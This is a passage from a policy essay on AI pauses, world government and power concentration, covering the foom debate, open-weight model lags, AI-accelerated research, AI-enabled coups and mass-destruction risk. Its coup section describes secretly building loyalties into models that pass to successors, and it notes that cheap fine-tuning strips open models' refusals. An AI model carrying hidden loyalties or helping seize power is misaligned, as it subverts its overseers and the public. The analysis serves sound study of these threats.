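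An antitrust exemption deserves the most suspicion. Competitors who agree to hold back new products act like a cartel, and the delay makes their existing products more valuable. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that the companies stop pretending they need an exemption. But Caplan's old argument against Cowen, that each member of such an agreement gains by secretly breaking it, applies here too. A voluntary slowdown would probably fail for the same reason cartels do, unless a government enforced it.

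The charge fits the waiting period less well, because neither version of the waiting period is an obvious way for Anthropic to enrich itself. If it applies only to a model much stronger than any before it, the leader has to wait while the followers catch up. If every American laboratory has to wait when it reaches the same level, their order stays the same and foreign competitors gain on all of them. Nor does everyone who distrusts the companies want less regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is a fool to want none, and objects only to leaving regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI.

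The harm done by a pause depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year through better medicine. A six-month pause would lose 5 million lives, or about 0.06 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the pause would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. Anyone who shares Alexander's estimate of 33 per cent will think the pause well worth it, provided it does any good at all.

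Hanson's comparison with nuclear power greatly raises the estimated loss of life from a pause. If a pause has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a fifty-year ban, the expected loss rises to about 55 million lives, and the pause has to lower the risk by nearly 0.7 percentage points to offset it. Supporters could answer much of this objection by writing an end date into the law, so that extending the pause needs a new vote.

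The least convincing objection to Amodei's current plan is that it would lead to tyranny. The plan would give one country's regulator power over a few very large companies, while courts, elections and other countries would remain. An international system is harder to judge. Inspectors can monitor a few hundred enormous data centres without bothering anyone else, which is much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera around their neck, as in Bostrom's scenario. Cheaper computing could change that. At the same rate of decline, the $14 million training run would cost about $14,000 after twenty years. Enforcing a treaty that still banned it would require monitoring hobbyists as well as corporations, and the system would start to resemble the one that Caplan and Thiel fear.

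## Could one project take control without a world government?

Competition can protect people from a world tyranny only while competitors remain. If one AI project, or the state behind it, could get far enough ahead of the others, it might impose its will on them and become a singleton without anyone agreeing to a world government. Refusing central control would not have prevented this. Such a risk would also strengthen Bostrom's objection to Caplan, that a world authority may be needed to stop a conqueror.

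Caplan dismissed this danger in his 2008 footnote because he thought modern communications would stop a first mover from keeping its monopoly. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports him. Only the United States had one from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb based partly on stolen American plans, and that monopoly did not make the United States ruler of the world. But an AI system that is good at AI research, unlike a bomb, can help build its successor, so a short lead in AI might grow by itself.

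### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

The disagreement dates back to 1998, when Hanson argued on a mailing list that if AI progress came from half a dozen big insights, somebody could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was very far from true, so progress probably depended on many little insights that take years to pick up. Yudkowsky (1998) answered with new research by the biologist Allen Orr, who disputed that evolution works through many tiny mutations. Orr found that the sizes of the mutations behind an adaptation follow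 an exponential distribution, with many small ones and a few large ones.

That distribution gives both men something. If an advance takes *n* steps whose sizes follow it, the largest step contributes on average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

of the total. With six steps that is 41 per cent, but with a hundred it is only about 5 per cent. Big insights can exist without any one of them deciding a race.

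By 2008 Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view, many people invent and improve technologies, and each technology becomes a starting point for others, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and then the railway. A single firm can't get far ahead in this kind of economy, because it depends on other people's inventions and they soon copy or buy its own.

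Yudkowsky replied that a machine able to improve itself would break the pattern, because earlier inventors got better tools but kept the same brains. An AI that rewrote its own program would be improving the inventor, and each improvement would help it find the next. In his exchange with Hanson, he compared this to the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away as long as each neutron led to slightly less than one new neutron. When the number reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes.

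The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose an AI system finds a change that makes it 10 percentage points better at research, and each gain leads to another that is *r* times as large. The gains add up to 20 points if *r* is 0.5 and 100 points if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else runs short.

Hanson can accept that growth could be explosive. He expects an economy of brain emulations to double every month or so. He can also accept that *r* exceeds 1 for the whole economy, where better computers help people everywhere design better computers, but deny that it does for any one project, which would lose most of that feedback if it worked alone. The main question is how much of an invention's benefit its owner can keep.

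The history of industrial Britain is less reassuring than Hanson's comparison suggests. Other countries copied Britain's machinery within decades, yet by 1920 Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's people. Even an invention that spreads gradually can reach some people too late to help them defend themselves.

When the debate came out as a free e-book, a post on Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive in "a gradual and decentralized manner", without a dramatic advantage for whoever came first. The post was more sceptical than Hanson about superintelligence itself, on the grounds that people learn more about the world from observation than from imagination, though there was little to observe then compared with now.

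### How long a lead lasts

If Caplan and Hanson are right, followers should soon match the leaders. One test is to compare proprietary AI models, which their developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each major open-weight model with the first publicly available proprietary model to score as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

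How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the day and the skill measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, narrower than through most of 2025.

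The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap about four months longer on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the longer figure is probably more accurate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two earlier estimates of the general gap.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
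|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

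The leading companies are also close to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October, and Google's best model was the closest it had been to the top since February. Judging by released models, no company has pulled far ahead of everyone else, and Hanson's forecast has held up well.

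Unreleased models are harder to judge. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a lead that looks like three months is actually six. Followers may also depend on those releases to catch up, because they can train their own models on a leader's answers, a technique called distillation. To the extent that they do, a leader could slow them down by not releasing its best model.

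Chips also spread less easily than ideas. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Modern communications let anyone download the AI model Kimi, but somebody with a thousand times the hardware can still run a thousand times as many copies.

### Whether the leaders are speeding themselves up

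The feedback Yudkowsky described has begun in a limited form. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the research tasks that the company's staff give to AI agents. In October 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their skills are very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the work on code that serves models to users.

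The work that agents can't do limits how much they speed up research overall. If AI did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). OpenAI cautioned in September, in an earlier report in the same series, that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress behind its measures of coding and experiments.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories'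 models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The results for unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also bears on Caplan's footnote. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently the company believes it has useful methods that its competitors lack and can keep them secret for a while.

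A doubled pace may require a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that AI systems improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so that

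speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra rounds the nine up to about ten, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

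The square root in her model also slows foom, because even a hundredfold increase in labour makes algorithmic progress only ten times as fast if the computing power for experiments stays the same. More labour alone doesn't give a project more chips. It has to buy them from suppliers who also sell to its competitors, much as Hanson would expect.

Whether a leader that speeds up pulls away from its followers depends on how much they speed up too. Suppose a leader three months ahead doubles its pace. After a year, a follower that kept the old pace will be seven and a half months behind, and one that sped up by half will be four and a half months behind. A follower that also doubled its pace will be only a month and a half behind, because the leader now makes the same progress in half the time. So if the leaders accelerate and the lag stays at three months, the followers are falling further behind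 in progress.

Faster growth also makes a lead of the same length a bigger advantage. An AI project three months ahead of a rival is 19 per cent more capable if abilities double every year, and eight times as capable if they double every month. Hanson's forecasts of explosive growth and of widely shared power are therefore compatible only if copying speeds up about as much as invention does.

A world government would still not automatically be safer. If Caplan's estimates applied to it, a world government that reliably prevented takeovers would reduce the risk of lasting tyranny only if the chance of a takeover were above about 25 per cent, even if every takeover would lead to such tyranny. Someone who finds Yudkowsky convincing may well put the chance of a takeover higher, although Yudkowsky mainly fears extinction rather than tyranny.

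### Seizing power from inside

Hadshar, who warned about extreme power concentration, shares Caplan's fear of a tyranny that nobody can remove, but locates the danger in companies and national governments. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could take over a country:

- A head of state or of a company replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that person alone.
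- Somebody at a developer secretly builds a loyalty into models that the army and the government later adopt. If those models help to train their successors, the loyalty may pass to them too.
- A few people keep exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Only exclusive access depends on being ahead of competitors. The other methods could work even if five companies were tied, so a reader who agrees with everything Hanson wrote in 2008 still has reason to worry about those methods.

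All three methods weaken an old protection against coups, the need for many people's help. In August 1991, when hard-liners tried to seize power in Moscow, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. If each person who knows of a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot with 1,000 members stays secret about once in 23,000 attempts, compared with about nine times in ten for a plot with ten members.

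A group that seized one country would not yet have a singleton, because other nuclear powers would remain. It would have to overcome them too, and its access to AI chips would affect its chances. A group that took over the United States would immediately have access to a large share of the world's AI hardware.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest ones. These measures divide power, so libertarians could support them without accepting a world authority. But somebody has to make the companies comply, and the obvious candidate is a national government, whose leaders may be the people planning the coup. Merging the leading companies into one national project would increase the danger by putting the strongest systems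 under a single chain of command and removing the competitors best able to notice that something was wrong.

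## Are small groups becoming more able to cause mass destruction?

Bostrom's case for watching everybody depends on the danger that ordinary individuals and small groups will gain the means to kill on a huge scale. This is different from the danger of plotters inside a leading AI company or a government, who would start with more power than nearly anyone else. If ordinary people and small groups are not gaining the means for mass killing, there is much less reason to accept preventive policing and the risks that Caplan and his allies see in it.

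When Hanson replied to Bostrom in 2018, many people in the technology industry were saying that small groups were already becoming more able to cause mass destruction. They pointed to guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft, computer hacking and financial crashes. Hanson answered that he had yet to see a data series showing that trend for any of them.

### The record of lone killers

Hanson added a quotation from Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine. In *Myth of the Lone Villain* (The Technium, 2012, later revised), Kelly claims that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. The weapons experts he asked put the limit at several hundred. Kelly argues that one person could kill that many long ago by poisoning people, setting a fire or sinking a ship, and that machine guns and drones have not raised the limit.

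The records mostly support him. According to *Terrorism is not effective*, William Unek had killed 57 people by 1957, and Woo Bum-kon killed between 56 and 62 in 1982. Bombings that the Chinese authorities blamed on one man killed 108 in 2001, and Anders Breivik killed 77 in Norway in 2011. The world's population more than doubled between 1957 and 2011, so the record should have risen somewhat by chance alone.

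Guns are the best candidate for the trend Hanson asked to see. The Incidental Economist's *Exponential growth in weapons lethality and the possibility of civic life* describes research by Alexander Kott of the US Army, whose data suggest that firepower, measured as the energy a weapon can fire per second per kilogram of its weight, doubles about every thirty years. The same blog had found that mass shootings in the United States were becoming more frequent and deadlier. At Kott's rate, firepower quadrupled between 1957 and 2017, yet the gunman who attacked Las Vegas in 2017 killed 60 people, about as many as Unek did. The growth in American shootings is real and terrible, but it is far below the scale that worries Bostrom.

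Kelly suspects that groups have not become deadlier per member either. The 19 hijackers of September 2001 killed about 150 people each. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and the two atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or roughly one to three per employee. He thinks killing on that scale takes many helpers, any of whom may refuse.

The second calculation is the wrong measure because it counts everyone who helped invent the bomb, whereas Bostrom asks how few people could use a weapon once somebody has invented it. Twelve men flew the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. If they killed 100,000 people, that is over 8,000 deaths per crew member. One of Hanson's readers made a similar point about money, noting that people who steal a weapon don't pay to develop it.

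### What the lethality index measures

Hanson also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a trend in an index of how deadly weapons are. The index comes from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a report for the US Army by the military historian Trevor Dupuy and his colleagues. As The Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016) explains it,

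lethality = rate of fire × targets per strike × range × accuracy × reliability

The rate of fire is the number of effective strikes in an hour under ideal conditions, with unlimited ammunition. The original report also includes how badly a strike disables its victim and, for some weapons, mobility. 24/7 Wall St.'s *This Is the Deadliest Weapon in History* (2023) lists scores of 20 for a sword and 661.5 million for a one-megaton hydrogen bomb.

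Sandberg found that the index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But when he divided it by cost, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle scored about the same, and the heavier weapons also needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

Unlike total lethality, which describes what one weapon can do, lethality per dollar describes what a given budget can buy, and it depends heavily on which costs are included. Sandberg's result is therefore best treated as a rough estimate. Suppose a machine gun scores 5,000 and costs $2,000, or 2.5 points per dollar. A one-megaton bomb would match it at a price of about $265 million. But *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Nielsen (2023), cites a 1996 estimate of $4.9 million for an American bomb of about that size, including development. That gives 135 points per dollar,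 so the two weapons are equal only if the bomb's price includes a large share of its supporting aircraft, crews and bases. The Dupuy Institute's *Cost and Lethality* lists many such expenses, from training to intelligence, and its author had never seen anyone compare lethality with cost.

Even a precise estimate of lethality per dollar would not show whether small groups are becoming more able to cause mass destruction. If hydrogen bombs and machine guns were equally lethal per dollar, $265 million would buy either one bomb or about 130,000 guns, but firing the guns would take 130,000 willing people. Testing Bostrom's fear would require tracking the smallest team and the smallest budget able to kill, say, a million people.

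### Whether AI can replace a team

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, shows how hard mass killing was for a determined group in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. Its attacks killed dozens, although Nielsen, in a later essay on superintelligence, cites a historian's claim that police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people.

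A plot to cause mass destruction has many steps, and any of them can fail. *Who should we fear more* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps and concludes that a powerful actor is more likely to cause one than the far more numerous weak actors. Suppose there are eight steps, and amateurs have a 30 per cent chance of completing each while a state laboratory has a 90 per cent chance. The laboratory succeeds 43 per cent of the time, and the amateurs about once in 15,000 attempts. About 6,500 amateur groups would then pose the same danger as one equally willing state.

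That supports the economists' suspicion of governments, but it also shows that a little help could matter a lot. If AI raised the amateurs' chance of success at each step from 30 to 40 per cent, they would succeed overall ten times as often.

Written tests suggest that AI models could help small groups considerably. In April 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical problems in virology. Experts averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. A month later Anthropic reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent.

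Success in the laboratory has been much harder to improve. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. If AI made each of eight independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all eight would be about 15 times as likely. A trial of this size therefore can't show whether an AI assistant is useless or very dangerous. The models it used were also more than a year old by the end of 2026.

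Progress is clearer in computer attacks, which need no laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this protection is weak once anyone can download the model. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading companies' models, so refusals by the leading models delay misuse for a limited time.

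Kelly has revised his post to answer the objection that AI could replace a villain's helpers. He argues that by the time AI can do this, society will be able to use the same AI to identify and block the villain. An emergency in October 2026 was a fair test of that idea, at least for software.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in the language in 2024, and that nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, turned the bugs into working attacks that could let a stranger take control of a server. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, months before most people heard of the danger.

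Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the emergency patches. Much wider activity began soon after the patches. On 21 October, website operators around the world, including government agencies, took their sites offline. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, warned against treating these shutdowns as evidence of successful attacks. Some attacks had succeeded by the end of the month, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of them.

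In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. The outcome alone can't show which, because the precautions may be why so little happened.

Kelly's argument held up well in this case. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did, and defenders used AI to test their repairs. Thousands of separate organizations protected themselves without a world authority directing them. They also had a private head start and a remedy that anyone could copy at almost no cost, advantages they might not have against a pathogen.

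The defence was also late and incomplete. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, noted that the small team of maintainers had known about the problem for two years. Many servers ran outdated versions. In November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another flaw that reopened the same route. AI had made old bugs that experts had judged harmless dangerous, which is some evidence that small groups are becoming more capable.

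Computers have greatly increased the number of strangers one person can harm from a distance, but so far they have not greatly increased the number one person can kill. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) argues that new technologies let criminals target anyone, anywhere. One of its examples draws on a man in California who tricked women and teenage girls into installing spyware so that he could blackmail them.

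### What a quiet record can show

No small group has killed 10,000 people in one attack in the eighty years since 1945. If the chance were the same every year, this record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual risk above about 3.7 per cent. The record is consistent with no risk at all, but also with an annual risk of 3.7 per cent, which would make such an attack about 98 per cent likely over the next century.

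A new invention could also change the risk suddenly. Dupuy and his colleagues warned in 1964 against assuming "an immutable law of nature which applies to weapons". They had found several abrupt jumps in lethality, and the atomic bomb was by far the largest. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that he spoke as an expert in explosives and that the bomb would never go off.

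Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and whose sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, so they would not suspect the danger until it was too late. Once they understand enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could start a fire that spreads across the sand and destroys everything in its path. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows why a safe history may be weak evidence about what new knowledge will make possible.

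It doesn't show that Earth is such a planet. Nielsen asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for a catastrophe, and admits that nobody can test this in the usual way because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. Two people could agree on all the evidence in this debate, yet one could put the chance at 5 per cent and the other at 50 per cent. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the first person would reject a world state based on Caplan's estimates, while the second might accept one.

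A reader on Overcoming Bias offered another reason to distrust the absence of a trend: people can only look back on a history they survived. That explains why nobody has recorded human extinction, but it explains much less about smaller disasters. If lone attackers had started killing hundreds of thousands of people, plenty of survivors would have been left to record it, so the absence of such attacks is evidence that they have been difficult.

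### Defence instead of surveillance

An invention's danger depends on the conditions around it. Nielsen points out that fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and that a germ's power to start a pandemic depends on people's immunity. Armies have also adapted to deadlier weapons. The Dupuy Institute reports that casualty rates in land battles have generally fallen since the seventeenth century because soldiers spread out. By the late twentieth century, 100,000 soldiers occupied 4,000 times as much ground as the same number did in antiquity.

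Nielsen therefore takes seriously the policy of developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology, which Bostrom also recommends. Its political advantage over surveillance is that it doesn't need everyone's cooperation. A country that has clean indoor air and can produce vaccines quickly is safer even if its neighbours refuse to monitor their laboratories.

Markets supply too little protection. Suppose an air-cleaning system costs a school $50,000, saves it $30,000 in sickness and saves the rest of the town $60,000 by slowing outbreaks. The school won't buy it, although the total benefit is $90,000. A subsidy of a little over $20,000 would make it worth buying. PHP had the same problem on a larger scale, since most of the web relied on a few maintainers. Nielsen suggests new financial instruments to pay for safety, or taxes on technologies that endanger other people, possibly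 including AI. National governments could do much of this without a world state.

In his later essay, Nielsen explains why defence might still fail. Societies usually allow inventions and deal with problems as they appear, and he thinks this works well in most cases. He expects it to keep working with AI for a while, so people who worry about catastrophe will mostly seem wrong. This approach could fail if superintelligent AI produced dangerous discoveries faster than institutions could respond. Some threats may also have no affordable defence, as Bostrom suspects of nuclear weapons.

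Scientists can sometimes act before there is a disaster to learn from. Several who had been working towards creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, concluded that immune systems might not recognize them. They published a warning and gave up the work. No world authority made them stop, but voluntary restraint won't stop somebody who wants to cause a catastrophe.

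For that reason Nielsen doesn't rule out surveillance. He asks whether it is possible to design a system that detects catastrophic plots and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet he sees surprisingly little harm from it. A large part of the difference is that Apple can't imprison him. He wants outside oversight, competition, and the work divided among bodies with different motives, but he has not worked out how to guarantee any of these.

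## Does rivalry between states protect people more than it endangers them?

Caplan, Hanson and Somin want many governments so that people can leave a bad one, copy a better one or hope for rescue from abroad. But independent governments can also fight, race to build weapons and ignore damage beyond their borders. The case for keeping the world divided depends on whether these protections outweigh the harm from war and neglect.

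### The risks of anarchy

At a 2008 meeting of risk researchers, another speaker warned that "the risks of government are quite severe". Hughes replied that people notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm that follows when nobody acts. He argued that even Stalin's worst excesses affected the average Soviet citizen less than the lack of any government affected the average Somali.

Somalia is a poor comparison for a world of many states, because its people lacked a government at home. Norwegians have a government with none above it, and they live very well. Hughes had better evidence in international agreements that nobody enforces. After China tried to hide its SARS outbreak, the World Health Organization wanted every country to report outbreaks within 24 hours, but it couldn't make any country comply. Hughes thought the Hyogo Framework, a United Nations plan for preparing countries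 for disasters, was exactly right except that it had no enforcement and little money.

Hughes wanted a standing UN army and international police able to pursue people who break weapons treaties. He also wanted machines that print DNA to be licensed and tracked. He thought it strange to worry about a future tyranny run from The Hague when nobody could organize an end to the killing in Darfur.

A world government might not have ended it either. If countries disagree about a massacre, their representatives in a world parliament will probably disagree too. Hughes also conceded that between a quarter and a half of humanity lived under authoritarian rule, so a representative world body would have to seat some "extremely odious regimes". He also wanted to promote democracy in those countries, but his figures support Somin's doubt that a world democracy would last.

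In *Singleton*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, accepts both sides' fears. He argues that a world government would reduce most of the large existential risks. The danger of nuclear war would fade, and a single strategy could replace a mess of national responses to a pandemic. The exception is a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The case for a world government therefore depends on how likely such a tyranny is, and Armstrong thought social scientists should try to find out.

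He warned them not to spend time on safeguards that could not change the decision about whether to unite. Suppose a world government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, or 6 per cent if it is completely transparent, and that tyranny is as bad as extinction. Transparency would change the decision only if union lowered other existential risks by between 6 and 10 percentage points. A 15-point reduction would justify union even without transparency, and a 3-point reduction would not justify it even with complete transparency.

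Armstrong's informal reading of history is more hopeful than Caplan's. Dictatorships did not look very stable to him. Regimes seemed most likely to get worse just after a violent change of power, and rarely seemed to get severely worse after the first few generations of leaders. But these regimes had neighbours, and Armstrong wondered whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France across the Channel, and whether the Eastern bloc would have collapsed if its people had had nowhere to go.

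### Exit, example and rescue

Independent states give emigrants somewhere to go, but they turn most would-be immigrants away. Somin, who favours nearly open borders, admits in his Cato Institute essay that a world government might make moving easier by abolishing national barriers. He notes, however, that many governments restrict movement even within their own territory.

A good example can spread democracy without a war. Somin thinks that the democratization of Spain and Portugal probably helped to inspire democracy in Latin America.

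Rescue by other states is much more dangerous, because an army that can overthrow a tyrant can also attack a decent neighbour. The Allies could free Europe from Hitler because they had armies able to conquer Germany. Nuclear weapons make this worse, since they protect tyrants from rescue as well as democracies from invasion. Somin replies that a world government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could destroy a rebellious city without fear of retaliation, whereas dictators who use terrible weapons on their own people now have to worry about how outsiders will respond.

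That protection has to last a very long time. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who objected that nuclear deterrence would have to last until the death of the sun. If rivalry carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophic war each year, humanity's chance of avoiding one for the next thousand years is only about 13.5 per cent. Ending the rivalry could be dangerous too. Bertrand Russell once argued that world government was so urgent, and Soviet consent so unlikely, that the West should wage war on the Soviet Union to get it.

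The essay also describes an older version of Caplan's worry. Immanuel Kant feared that the subjects of a world tyrant would have no foreign army to free them and nowhere to flee, so he preferred a confederation of sovereign states. The political scientist Daniel Deudney answers that rulers usually justify conscription, censorship and martial law by pointing to foreign enemies, and a world government would have none.

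### Europe and China

Historians often compare Europe with China, two regions of similar size, to study the effects of political division. Between 1000 and 1799, Europe had an average of nearly 85 sovereign states and China had 1.5, according to Dincecco and Wang's *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run* (2018).

Unity did not bring China peace. Dincecco and Wang count 856 major land conflicts in Europe over those eight centuries and 1,468 in China. Most of Europe's were between states, but more than 65 per cent of China's, or over 950, were rebellions and civil wars. China therefore had more internal conflicts than Europe had conflicts of all kinds. One of Armstrong's readers had predicted that a world government would similarly turn wars between states into fights between groups within one state. Part of the contrast comes from how wars are classified, since a war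 between two provinces counts as international if each has its own king. China also had more people for most of the period.

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) counts five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe. The economists, one of them at George Mason University, argue that a unified China avoided wasteful rivalry. It had lower taxes than Europe and its population grew faster in peacetime, but when the empire collapsed, there was no neighbouring Chinese state to limit the damage. Most of the victims died of disease and hunger rather than in battle.

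This weakly supports the economists' fear of a single government. Ko and colleagues call all the death tolls "highly speculative", and they think nomads from the Eurasian steppe helped cause both China's unity and its worst disasters. They estimate that one extra nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability of China being unified by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. A world state would have no nomads beyond its borders, so it might escape that source of collapse.

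Stopping in 1750 leaves out the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars, in which rivalry between states killed tens of millions of people. It also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, an uprising within China that killed perhaps 20 million.

The economists' best evidence concerns political freedom. Representative government flourished only in Europe, and Dincecco and Wang explain this with a model in which a ruler needs money for defence and can either seize it from the elite or bargain for it. The elite can pay, demand something in return or move abroad. A European ruler often had enemies on several sides and couldn't risk losing rich taxpayers to a nearby state, so he had reason to offer them a say in government. China's elite had few places to go, so the emperor could tax them without giving up control.

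Exit worked as the economists say it should, but mostly for people with money, since serfs could not threaten to take wealth to another kingdom. The bargain also depended on the danger of war, which made rulers need money. Dincecco and Onorato trace the growth of Europe's cities and wealth partly to its constant warfare. Governments today compete for companies and skilled workers without threatening to invade one another, so some of this pressure can persist in peacetime. It is hard to say how much, because medieval Europe never had this competition without war.

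China's history also weakens Deudney's reply to Kant. Chinese emperors faced only one major recurring foreign threat, yet Dincecco and Wang argue that the state used the danger of rebellion at home to strengthen its coercive power. A world government could use the threat of separatists or terrorists in the same way.

### How long states last

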